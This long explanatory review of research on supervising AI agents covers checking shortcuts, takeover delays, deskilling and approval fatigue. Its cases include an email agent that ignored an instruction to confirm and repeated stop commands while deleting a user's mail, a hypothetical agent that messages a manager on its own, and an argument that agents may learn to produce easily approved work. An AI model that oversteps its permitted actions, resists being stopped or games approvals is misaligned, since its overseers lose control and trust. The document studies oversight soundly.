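When they lacked the knowledge to judge the agent's work, they tended to trust the agent. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when the results matched. Agreement is some evidence, but two agents can misread a vague request in the same way. If the analyst asked two agents for "sales figures", both might choose gross sales.

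Some of these developers were careful enough to read every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, and relaxed only for prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because a full review takes a lot of work. Code that someone else wrote takes longer to understand, and one developer spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change a font size. Corrections add more work, because an agent that fixes one thing may alter another, and developers felt they had to review everything again after each one. The interviews help explain why people take shortcuts, but they can't establish how many errors the shortcuts let through.

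### What checking costs

Checking can be tiring even when the AI makes the job easier overall. In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 60 people do three Python tasks, and compared three ways of using the same AI model with working unaided. AI help reduced workload, saved time and improved the results. But stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and a measure of "verification load" partly accounted for the rise. The measure combines signs such as failed runs, rewritten code, pauses and switches between activities. A hard problem can produce all of these by itself, so the link with fatigue may not be due to checking alone.

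*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) measured spare attention more directly. Twenty computer science students read pieces of Java code, with or without a chatbot to help, while a small motor on the arm or shoulder vibrated every few seconds. They pressed a button each time they felt it, and slower reactions indicated less spare attention. The students reacted 11.2 per cent more slowly when they had the chatbot, yet they did not rate the work as more demanding. They were still 6.9 per cent slower during the quiz that followed, when the chatbot was no longer available.

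The slowdown reflects everything involved in using the chatbot, including writing questions and reading replies, as well as checking. The students also scored too well in both conditions to show whether the help was worth having. Still, the result is a warning for anyone who checks an agent's work between paragraphs. The analyst could believe that a check hadn't slowed her down when it was still slowing her work on the next paragraph.

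### Following the agent's path

Agents that use the web also encounter dark patterns, which are designs meant to manipulate visitors, such as consent boxes already ticked or a hidden charge. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built one into each of 16 web tasks. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight by watching recordings. They could approve the agent's actions by letting a recording run, or skip the task if they disagreed.

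People avoided ten of the 16 tricks more often when they supervised the agent than when they worked alone, did equally well on four and did worse on two. The share who avoided harmful default settings rose from 33 to 80 per cent. Much of the improvement came from caution. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, so they could avoid a trick without spotting it. However, they lost nothing by skipping a recording, whereas a busy user who stops an agent has to do the job some other way.

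Participants noticed slightly less manipulation when supervising the agent than when doing the tasks themselves. They reported none in 66 per cent of supervised tasks and in 59 per cent of the tasks they did themselves. Several said they had looked only at what the agent selected. One said of the alternatives on a shopping page, "I did not even see other ones". The display added to the problem by showing the agent's written plan on one side and its actions on the other. Eight people said they switched between the two and often missed actions, and 13 had to guess why the agent had made its choices.

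The analyst could make the same mistake even if she checks carefully. If she follows the agent's link to the northern folder, it takes her to the column the agent used. She sees 1.2 million, confirms that the agent copied it correctly, and never looks at the column of returns beside it.

### Checking with other work waiting

Most of the people in these experiments had nothing to do besides the experimental task. The students with the vibrating motor only had to press a button, and the participants who ran three jobs at once were supervising all three. *Looks Fine to Me* gave people even more reason to be careful, because the agent made errors in four tasks out of six and participants filled in a questionnaire after each task about how thoroughly they had checked. *Sidekick* (2026) came closer to the analyst's position by having 30 people do arithmetic while an agent filled in a spreadsheet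 that contained planted errors.

A competing task probably does the most harm by affecting which checks a person chooses. Rerunning an example or adding up a column takes little thought, and a person can do it between two paragraphs. Working out how the result might be wrong takes longer and involves little typing. In the coding experiment, people spent 62 per cent of the time without typing when they fixed the silent error, and 43 per cent when they did not. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that they were reading and thinking in those pauses. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people do not easily switch from quick, habitual judgement to careful analysis in the middle of a task. If so, busy users will keep doing the easy checks and drop the ones that could find an error.

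This makes quick glances even less useful. The participants who fixed two in five silent errors had several minutes for each task. If the analyst recognises only one error in ten during a ten-second look, her chance of catching an error in time by glancing every two minutes falls from 10 per cent to 2.5 per cent.

She has some advantages over people in a laboratory. She knows the company, her name is on the report, and she may already think that the north had a poor year. One participant in the coding experiment admitted to putting in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. A busy expert may therefore do better than the experimental results suggest.

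She can also do the hard thinking before she starts to write. If she picks one large order that a northern customer returned, she can later see whether the agent subtracted it from the total. That check takes only a minute on a busy afternoon and would expose the 1.2 million, but only if she has thought of returns beforehand.

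## Losing track of the work and taking it over again

Suppose the analyst did think of returns, and her check works. The returned order is still in the northern total, so the 1.2 million must be gross sales. She has found and understood the error, but she is halfway through a paragraph and the agent is still running.

She has to stop the agent before it does anything else with the figure. Then she has to find out which cells depend on the 1.2 million, whether the agent also used gross sales for the other four offices, and who has heard about the northern growth. From this she rebuilds a picture of the whole job, including the parts the agent hasn't reached. She decides whether to correct the sheet herself or give the agent better instructions, and what to tell the northern manager, and then acts on both decisions. Finally she returns to her paragraph, which describes a northern recovery that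 didn't happen.

### Stopping the agent

Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, had trouble with the first of these steps in February 2026. She had connected OpenClaw, an agent that manages email and calendars, to her inbox and told it to confirm before acting. It started deleting her emails anyway. She repeatedly told it to stop, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote on X, in a post quoted in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026). She had to run to the computer that hosted the agent.

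Yue had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, and she called moving from that to her real one a "rookie mistake". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* describes what probably went wrong. A long session fills the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and the software then compresses the text to make room. Yue said the compression dropped her earlier instruction to ask first. She found out only when the deletions began.

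The accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. The AI Incident Database describes an attempt to delete emails, while Windows Central reports that the agent deleted "a huge chunk" of Yue's emails. All the accounts rely on Yue's own posts, so they are not independent evidence of what the agent did.

Yue noticed the problem as it happened and knew at once that it was wrong, which put her in a much better position than the analyst. But a typed command works only if the agent reads and obeys it. Shutting down the program works regardless, but she could do that only from another room. The delay matters because agents work fast. If an agent deletes two emails a second and its user takes 45 seconds to reach the right machine, she loses 90 emails after noticing the problem.

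Yue is an expert on this kind of failure, but finding the cause took her longer than stopping the agent. When someone suggested that other instructions had told it to be proactive, she replied that she had already deleted all the ones she could find, but wrote, "Maybe I missed something."

### What people lose when a machine decides for them

The analyst may know a lot about what her agent has been doing and still be poorly prepared to take over. In 1995 Mica Endsley, who divided situation awareness into perceiving, understanding and foreseeing, tested this with a colleague. They gave people a car navigation task with decisions such as which route to take. Some had help from an expert system, a program that reasons from stored knowledge, and others had none. At the lowest level of automation, the system only made recommendations. At higher levels it acted if the person agreed, or acted unless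 the person objected, and at the highest it decided alone. Then the system failed, and everyone had to decide for themselves.

People who had been relying on the system took longer to decide than people who had been working by hand. They perceived the situation about as well but understood less of what it meant for their journey, and understanding was worst under full automation. The researchers attributed this to the change from active to passive processing, since a person watching a program choose a route doesn't have to relate the facts to each other as they would when choosing it themselves. Participants had no other task to distract them, so divided attention can't explain the loss. An analyst who is writing a report while supervising an agent has the added difficulty of divided attention.

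Carrying out the work, as well as deciding on it, seems to help people take over when automation fails. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people did a simulated control task, sharing the work with a machine in many different ways. While the machine worked, they benefited most from having it carry out the actions. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

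Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a general version of this finding, the lumberjack effect, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. More automation improves performance while it works but makes the failure worse when it doesn't, just as taller trees fall further. Three of them had helped to establish the pattern in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. In that analysis, automation was greater in degree if it did more at any one stage of the work or extended to later stages. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

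The meta-analysis measured how consistently performance rose or fell with the degree of automation, on a scale from −1 to +1. Routine performance scored +0.51. Performance after people had to resume the task by hand scored −0.34, and situation awareness scored −0.29. The last two averages are modest, and results varied a lot between experiments. Four of the 11 experiments on situation awareness found no effect, and two found that it improved. The analysis used only rankings, so it doesn't measure how many seconds or errors the extra automation adds.

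Its most quoted result is that the damage is greatest when automation goes from analysing information to choosing what to do. In the experiments that crossed this boundary, the score for resuming by hand fell to −0.90, but the figures for individual experiments imply that only two of them contributed to that score. If the boundary is real, the analyst's agent crossed it, because it chose the column and decided to write to the manager.

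Researchers have since disputed whether any of this applies to professionals. Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators on realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues replied, as their title indicates, that a study in which the degree of automation had no effect was not a proper test.

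The results of the meta-analysis's three experiments with experts did not stand out from the rest, but three experiments are too few to settle whether experts differ. The analyst is an expert on her own report, so she may keep a better picture of it than a student would of an unfamiliar simulation. But unlike the nuclear operators, she also has a report to write.

### How long drivers take

Automated driving is the closest well-studied case of a supervisor who is busy with something else. At level 3 automation, the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the person in the driver's seat may read or watch a film. When the car reaches the limit of what it can handle, it issues a takeover request, usually a sound and a symbol, and the person has to drive.

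*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments involving 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for different conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds, while a hands-free visual task added only 0.29 seconds. People were one second faster the second time they had to take over, so those whose automation seldom fails may be slower because they get little practice.

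Takeover time runs only until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button, and a driver can do any of these without knowing what is going on. The analyst would do well by this measure simply because her hands are already on the keyboard.

Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, measured how long 60 drivers in a simulator took to take over from the automation. Some were playing Tetris on a tablet, a game chosen because it is hard to put down. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, followed 37 drivers for longer, until their steering settled. Together, the two experiments give a rough sequence of what happens when a driver takes over.

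| What the driver has done | Seconds | What the analyst would be doing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 | Opening the spreadsheet | Kuehn and colleagues |
| Put hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 | Finding the pause button | Kuehn and colleagues |
| Switched off the automation | 7–8 | Stopping the agent | Kuehn and colleagues |
| Checked a mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 | Looking for other things it has changed | Kuehn and colleagues |
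| Steadied the steering | 35–40 | Making corrections that don't need correcting | Merat and colleagues |

The first four rows give the time by which 90 per cent of the most distracted drivers had responded to the request. The last row comes from a different simulator and different people, and its time is counted from when the automation switched off, so the rows don't form a single timeline. Still, the gap between acting and understanding is large. Drivers turned off the automation several seconds before they checked their speed or what was beside them. Some of their reactions came up to five seconds later than those of people who had been driving by hand in the same situation. Even drivers who only had to monitor the car were slower than those who had been driving it.

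Merat and colleagues also varied when the automation returned control to the driver. In one drive it switched off every six minutes, and in another it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. Steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle in both, although after the first ten seconds it was steadier when the switch-off was regular and drivers could predict it. The analyst can't predict when she will have to take over, because she finds the error only when she happens to check.

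A fast takeover can even be a bad sign. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) reports on 97 people who read, ate, did puzzles or used a phone while a simulated car drove itself. People using phones often kept using them as they began to drive, so they took over quickly but may not have understood the demands of the road. Participants in general looked mostly at the road and the speedometer and rarely checked their mirrors, partly because they were told only to take over as soon as they felt ready and safe.

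Research on how much warning drivers need allows for this gap. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) compared the warning times that researchers recommend with the time drivers took to respond. Drivers in the experiments they used took an average of 2.65 seconds, and the recommended warnings allowed six seconds more than that. Some drivers need much longer than the average. But drivers may take a very early warning for a false alarm and ignore it.

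### Where the comparison with driving fails

A driver at 120 kilometres an hour who needs 15 seconds to check the mirror and speedometer travels half a kilometre in that time. The analyst can usually pause her agent and take as long as she likes, so the times from driving don't apply to her directly, and she can avoid the driver's worst problem, having to act before understanding the situation.

She may not avoid it, though. Even though she doesn't have to hurry, nothing makes her look past the first error. Changing 1.2 million to 1.0 million takes five seconds and feels like taking control. But if the agent used gross sales for all five offices, she now has one correct row and four wrong ones, which makes the comparison between regions worse than before.

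The pause also helps less than it seems to, because she needs to know what the agent has already done. A driver mostly needs to know where the other cars are and where they will be shortly, and what the car did 20 minutes ago hardly matters. But every choice the agent made 20 minutes ago is still in the analyst's spreadsheet, and the current state of the sheet doesn't show which choices were wrong. If the agent took 50 steps and she needs 20 seconds to understand each one, going through them takes about 17 minutes. A good summary could shorten that if it includes the step that matters.

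Drivers in these experiments also had the advantage of a car that alerted them when they needed to take over. Kuehn and colleagues programmed theirs to recognise every limit correctly and never raise a false alarm. An analyst gets no alert when an agent makes a silent error. The driving figures therefore measure only how people respond after an alert. They exclude the time the analyst spends unaware that anything is wrong, which could be most of the afternoon.

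Finally, pausing the agent only prevents further actions. The question about northern growth is already in the manager's inbox, and if he has passed the good news to his own boss, the analyst can't see or correct part of the damage. Most sent messages can't be recalled, unlike deleted files, which are sometimes recoverable. She should therefore find out what information has already gone out before she starts fixing cells, because people can keep spreading a false figure while the agent is stopped.

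### Getting back to the paragraph

After repairing the agent's work, the analyst still has a report to write. Psychologists call the time between the end of an interruption and the first action on the original task the resumption lag. During that time, people have to remember what they were trying to do and how far they had got. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) found that people took longer to resume after longer and more demanding interruptions, and repairing an agent's work is both long and demanding.

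Even very short interruptions do some harm. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (2014), Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick had 300 people carry out steps in a fixed order and interrupted them with a brief typing task. Interruptions of about 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people lost their place, and those of about 4.4 seconds tripled it. Writing a paragraph is less rigid than following fixed steps, but the result suggests that even a glance at the agent could make the analyst lose her train of thought.

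In offices, the delay can run to minutes. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, recorded how 27 people used their computers over two weeks. When an email or message alert drew them away, they spent nearly ten minutes on average dealing with the interruption, and then another 10 to 15 minutes before they were properly back at the original task. Much of the second delay arose because people tended to look at other things before returning, not because they had forgotten their work. An analyst who opens her email to write to the northern manager may likewise stop to read other messages.

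The agent can still be worth using despite these drawbacks. Suppose that compiling the figures by hand takes an hour, that supervising the agent takes ten minutes, and that one report in five needs a takeover. If each takeover takes 45 minutes, including the time to get back to writing, the average is 10 + 0.2 × 45, or 19 minutes a report. She saves an average of 41 minutes a report, as long as she catches the errors. But the 45 minutes all come at once, and if they come an hour before the deadline, she may be tempted to correct the one cell and move on.

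Unlike a driver, she can pause the agent, finish her sentence, and note what the next one should say before she starts tracing the error. This will make the unfinished paragraph easier to resume, and the delay won't harm the spreadsheet. The exception is the message to the northern manager, who may act on the wrong number while she is still writing.

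## How delegated skills fade

The analyst can trace the wrong figure because she used to compile the report herself. If the agent does the job from now on, that ability may fade.

Some of what the analyst loses will be manual skill, such as building formulas quickly. She may also lose the thinking that went with it, such as keeping track of which offices still owe her figures or sensing that a total is too high. A new colleague who starts out with an agent may never acquire that expertise. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses its title for this problem and "deskilling" for experts who get worse when they stop practising. The loss of manual skill matters least for oversight, because an analyst who has forgotten her spreadsheet shortcuts can still see that 1.2 million is wrong.

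### What airline pilots kept and lost

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, including 623 in the past year.

The pilots had kept most of their hand-flying skill. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes flew with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer, turned off. Yet when all 16 flew an arrival that way, they strayed significantly from just one of 48 assigned courses. They missed seven of 48 assigned speeds and five of 48 altitudes, which Casner and colleagues regarded as rustiness.

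Navigation went much worse. The pilots had to find their way by radio beacon, without the flight computer that normally follows the route for them, and none of them ever practised this. They remembered how to work the equipment, but seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the heading printed on their chart, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no significant error. Casner told Inside Science that a pilot without the automation needs a mental picture of the flight: "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it."

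The researchers also switched off the warning system and made some instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five never checked the other altimeters in the cockpit. Twelve followed the faulty reading until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Someone in the analyst's position could similarly say that northern growth looks high and then keep writing about it.

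Casner and colleagues inferred the decline from the uneven results, because they had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had kept practising. An older experiment they describe supports the inference. In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The trainees had retained their handling of the controls well, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly.

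The pilots whose thoughts wandered more often from the flight also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their navigation skills if they follow what the computer is doing and lose them if they let their minds drift. If so, people who supervise an agent attentively might keep their skills too, but a correlation among 16 pilots can't establish this. Distraction during the test may simply have made pilots fly worse.

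### Doctors on days without AI

The best-known evidence that AI itself weakens expert skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen as the camera passes them. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced the software and the three months after.

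The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had the software, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, on days without AI, the rate was 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Busier doctors or different patients might explain the lower rate. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The decline persisted, however, after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Rates fell most at the two clinics where they had started highest, as they would if an unusually good few months had been followed by ordinary ones. With the software switched on, doctors found adenomas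 in only 25.3 per cent of patients, less than they had found without it a few months earlier. Either the software failed to make up for a real decline in the doctors' skill, or there were fewer adenomas to find.

Even if the decline was real, lack of practice is an unlikely explanation. After the software arrived, the doctors still did 47 per cent of their procedures without it. That was 648 unaided colonoscopies in three months, down from 795, which is not much less practice. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. Such a lapse of attention might disappear quickly if the software were permanently removed.

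A later trial fits this idea. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before the AI was introduced and 27.2 per cent after it was removed. These results are consistent with a small decline, but not with one as large as the Polish result. However, the two studies counted different things, and the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days.

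*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year study of 53 doctors with access to AI. When they worked without it, those who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others did not change significantly. Three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, so AI could still have held them back. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, who have since called their work hypothesis-generating.

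### Learning a skill with AI at hand

The evidence on beginners is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign them to work with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI help.

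The group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without it 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining faults in code, which is the skill a supervisor needs most. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the errors that people without AI had to fix themselves. AI did not save significant time on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

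Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

| How people used the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
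| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The people in the top three rows learned about as much as those without AI, or more. But they chose their own approach, and someone who asks follow-up questions may be a better learner to begin with. The groups are also tiny, and the 86 per cent is the average of just two people. The table is therefore more useful for choosing an approach to try than for estimating how much it will help.

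Users of a chat assistant must still ask for each piece of code and decide what to do with it. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm skills more because they demand less thought. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page, either with an agent that edited their code or with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Students with the agent produced better pages faster, but they did much worse on questions about their own code, even though they could review each edit and read summaries of the agent's work. Everyone then had to add features without the agent. The agent group did only slightly better, and that advantage reversed once the researchers allowed for the better code it had started with.

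Some beginners do benefit from AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with polyp-detection software later scored better on quality measures, though the study used past records from only six doctors. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software, but kept no significant gain when it was removed. A trainee using this software gets practice and feedback together because she still moves the camera and looks at every growth it marks, whereas the analyst's new colleague gets a finished spreadsheet.

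### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue from findings like these that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who use agents do less of the thinking their work requires, so their skills fade. They then rely on shortcuts when they check the agent, and because the agent rarely needs their help, they disengage further. If developers train agents on users' approvals, careless approvals may teach the agents to produce work that is easy to approve rather than correct. The evidence for these steps is uneven.

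| Step in the argument | What researchers have measured in agent users | What the argument borrows from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| People understand delegated work less well | Lower comprehension after one session (Balepur and colleagues) | Lower quiz scores with a chat assistant (Shen and Tamkin) |
| Over months, they lose skills they had | No measurements in these studies | Pilots' weak navigation; conflicting results from colonoscopy |
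| Less skilled people catch fewer errors | Beginners fixed fewer silent errors than advanced programmers (Dissanayake and colleagues) | Pilots who noticed a fault but didn't cross-check it |
| Careless approvals make agents harder to oversee | No measurements in these studies | Chatbots that flatter users, who prefer them |

The second step matters most for someone like the analyst, who already has the skill. *Agents That Teach* (2026) describes skill erosion from coding agents as underexamined, and the longer studies of AI users rely on self-reports. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed AI users in three waves, and the share who treated AI as normal for regular work rose from 19 to 65 per cent. It interprets changes in their confidence as a loss of skill. But people judge their own skills poorly, and *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with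 Generative AI* (2026) warns that professionals may not know how far theirs have decayed. A survey of 319 knowledge workers, summarised in *Vibe Coding* (2026), linked confidence in AI to less critical thinking and confidence in one's own skills to more. Thinking less critically might lead people to trust AI more, so the survey doesn't establish that AI caused the difference.

In their slogan, Mitchell and colleagues also wrongly attribute the decline in skill to oversight. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people caught more silent errors after seeing their first results, so a short spell of oversight with feedback seems to have improved their checking. Most users are never told what they missed. Any decline is more likely to happen because people stop doing the work and never learn which of their checks failed.

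Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must follow and authorise as they happen. This is a good reason to think overseeing agents will stay difficult, but it doesn't show that overseers get worse at it over time.

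### When the primary task keeps the delegated skill alive

The analyst still writes about regional sales every quarter, but that keeps her able to judge the spreadsheet only if the writing uses the knowledge that the check requires.

Someone who writes a sales report from figures an agent compiles still uses some of what she knew when she compiled them herself. To write about the north, she has to know which customers left and how the year has gone, so a sudden recovery there should surprise her. But she doesn't need to know where the northern office records its returns to write the report. She used that fact only when she compiled the figures, and she needs it to explain the recovery. Without it, she may conclude that the north had a good quarter after all.

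The pilots were in much the same position. They flew hundreds of hours a year, and 11 of the 16 at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp. This maintained their hand-flying skills, but the computer still did the navigating.

The programming experiments give mixed evidence on whether general skill makes up for not doing the work oneself. Among the students who used an agent, those who already knew more about web programming understood the resulting code better, so general skill carried over to work they had not done. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, though, even programmers with at least seven years' experience scored lower on average if they had used AI. Their experience didn't replace learning how this library behaved. The analyst's general sense of the business will probably last, but her knowledge of how each office keeps its books goes out of date, because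 she may not hear about it if, for example, the southern office changes its forms.

### Skills that can be let go

Some skills can fade without causing a problem. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues argue that doctors with reliable software may reasonably spend less effort scanning each frame and more deciding what to do about the growths they find. They call this "skill reallocation" and compare it to what happened with calculators and autopilots. They think it becomes unsafe when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need if the software is missing or misleading.

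The comparison with calculators holds for part of the analyst's job. She can forget how to write a growth formula, because the agent will get it right and she can test it in seconds. But unlike a calculator, the agent also chooses which numbers to use. It chose gross sales, and she can't object to that unless she knows there were other options.

She can also write down some of what she knows. It takes a minute to note that the north lists returns in a separate column, and the note will help both her, once she has forgotten, and the new colleague. But notes cover only the problems she already knows about. Finding a new one takes someone who still understands how the figures fit together, and if the agent fails on the day of the deadline, someone has to be able to compile the figures.

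### How much practice is enough

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the delegated task without AI, or rotate between assisted and unassisted work. Van de Sande and colleagues likewise want hospitals to schedule periods with the software switched off. Neither group says how often, and there is little evidence to support a specific frequency.

Aviation offers a rough guide to how often people need to practice. The four-month experiment suggests that cognitive skills need practice more often than every four months, however well people first learned them. The rules that Casner and colleagues describe let pilots go almost two years without flying before they lose the right to fly alone by sight, but only six months before they lose the right to fly on instruments, which takes more thought. These limits are for people who have stopped flying altogether, and someone who still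 does related work may forget more slowly.

What people practise seems to matter, as well as how often they practise. Pilots who said they had at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better than other pilots when the instruments failed. Casner and colleagues suggest that airline training covers a few familiar failures, which would not prepare pilots for a new one. If the Polish result is real, those doctors fell below their old level even though they still did nearly half of their procedures unaided.

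The analyst could stay in practice by compiling one region by hand each quarter instead of one full report a year. If a region takes 12 minutes, she would spend 48 minutes a year on this. Compiling one report by hand would lose her slightly less time, the 41 minutes the agent was earlier assumed to save on each report, or a quarter of its yearly benefit. But it would leave 12 months between practices instead of three. The quarterly exercise also gives her an independent figure to compare with the agent's, and it may make her more alert to the rest of its work. If she takes the regions in turn, she will open the northern folder only once every 15 months, so she should practise more often on the offices with the most unusual books.

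The analyst also has to follow through on working by hand. In an early trial of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35 per cent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after more explicit instructions. She has better reasons to keep her word than strangers working online for a flat fee, but she will be near a deadline, doing something the agent could finish in a minute.

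Her new colleague needs more than occasional practice because he hasn't built the skill yet. He could compile his first few reports himself and ask the AI to explain what he doesn't understand, much like the programmers who asked only about concepts. Those programmers took about two and a half minutes longer than the ones who had the AI write everything, but they scored 65 per cent on the quiz, compared with 39 per cent for the other group.

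## When an agent should ask for approval

Practice helps the analyst judge the agent's work, but only when she looks at it. An approval prompt makes her look, because the agent can't take its next action until she answers. If the prompt shows her the message to the northern manager before the agent sends it, she doesn't have to notice for herself that the agent is about to write to someone, and she can stop the message before it does any harm.

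The prompt still interrupts her writing, though, and the question about northern growth looks sensible. She could refuse it for the right reason only if she doubted a figure that the prompt may not show.

### How a decision becomes a habit

An agent that asks for approval before every action will mostly ask about harmless ones. Suppose the analyst's agent asks 60 times while it compiles the report, usually to open a folder or fill in some cells. If she takes five seconds to read each request and another 20 to get back to her sentence, the requests take 25 minutes. That is more than half of the 41 minutes the agent saved her per report in the earlier example. She can reduce the delay by approving requests without reading them, and on most days this will cause no harm.

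When an agent asks for approval, "yes" is almost always the right answer, and it lets the agent continue. After enough prompts, the user responds to the appearance of the box instead of what it says. *More Harm Than Good?* (Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) quotes an earlier complaint that security prompts train people to dismiss them "quickly and carelessly". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls the problem approval fatigue. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93 per cent of prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent. By August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent.

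As of June, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts turned off.

A high approval rate may mean that people are careless or that few requests are bad. Leaving aside good actions that people refuse by mistake, the refusal rate is the share of requests that are bad multiplied by the share of bad ones that people catch. If people refuse 3 per cent of requests, they catch every bad one when 3 per cent are bad, but miss most of them when 20 per cent are bad. To tell these two cases apart, someone has to plant a request that is known to be bad.

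### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command, using 1,053 professional testers hired by a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one ordinary approval prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

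Testers refused the commands in 143 sessions, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, software that allows or blocks actions in place of the user, blocked them in 937, or 89 per cent.

| | Reviewer blocked the command | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the tester's decision to the reviewer's would have stopped only six more commands, raising the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. But these testers were answering a stream of prompts, and someone who saw only the few that a reviewer couldn't settle might read each one more closely.

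Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's catch rate did not change. If an analyst had to answer 60 prompts, the message to the northern manager might therefore come up when the analyst was least likely to read it. Busy people in Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment also missed more late in the session.

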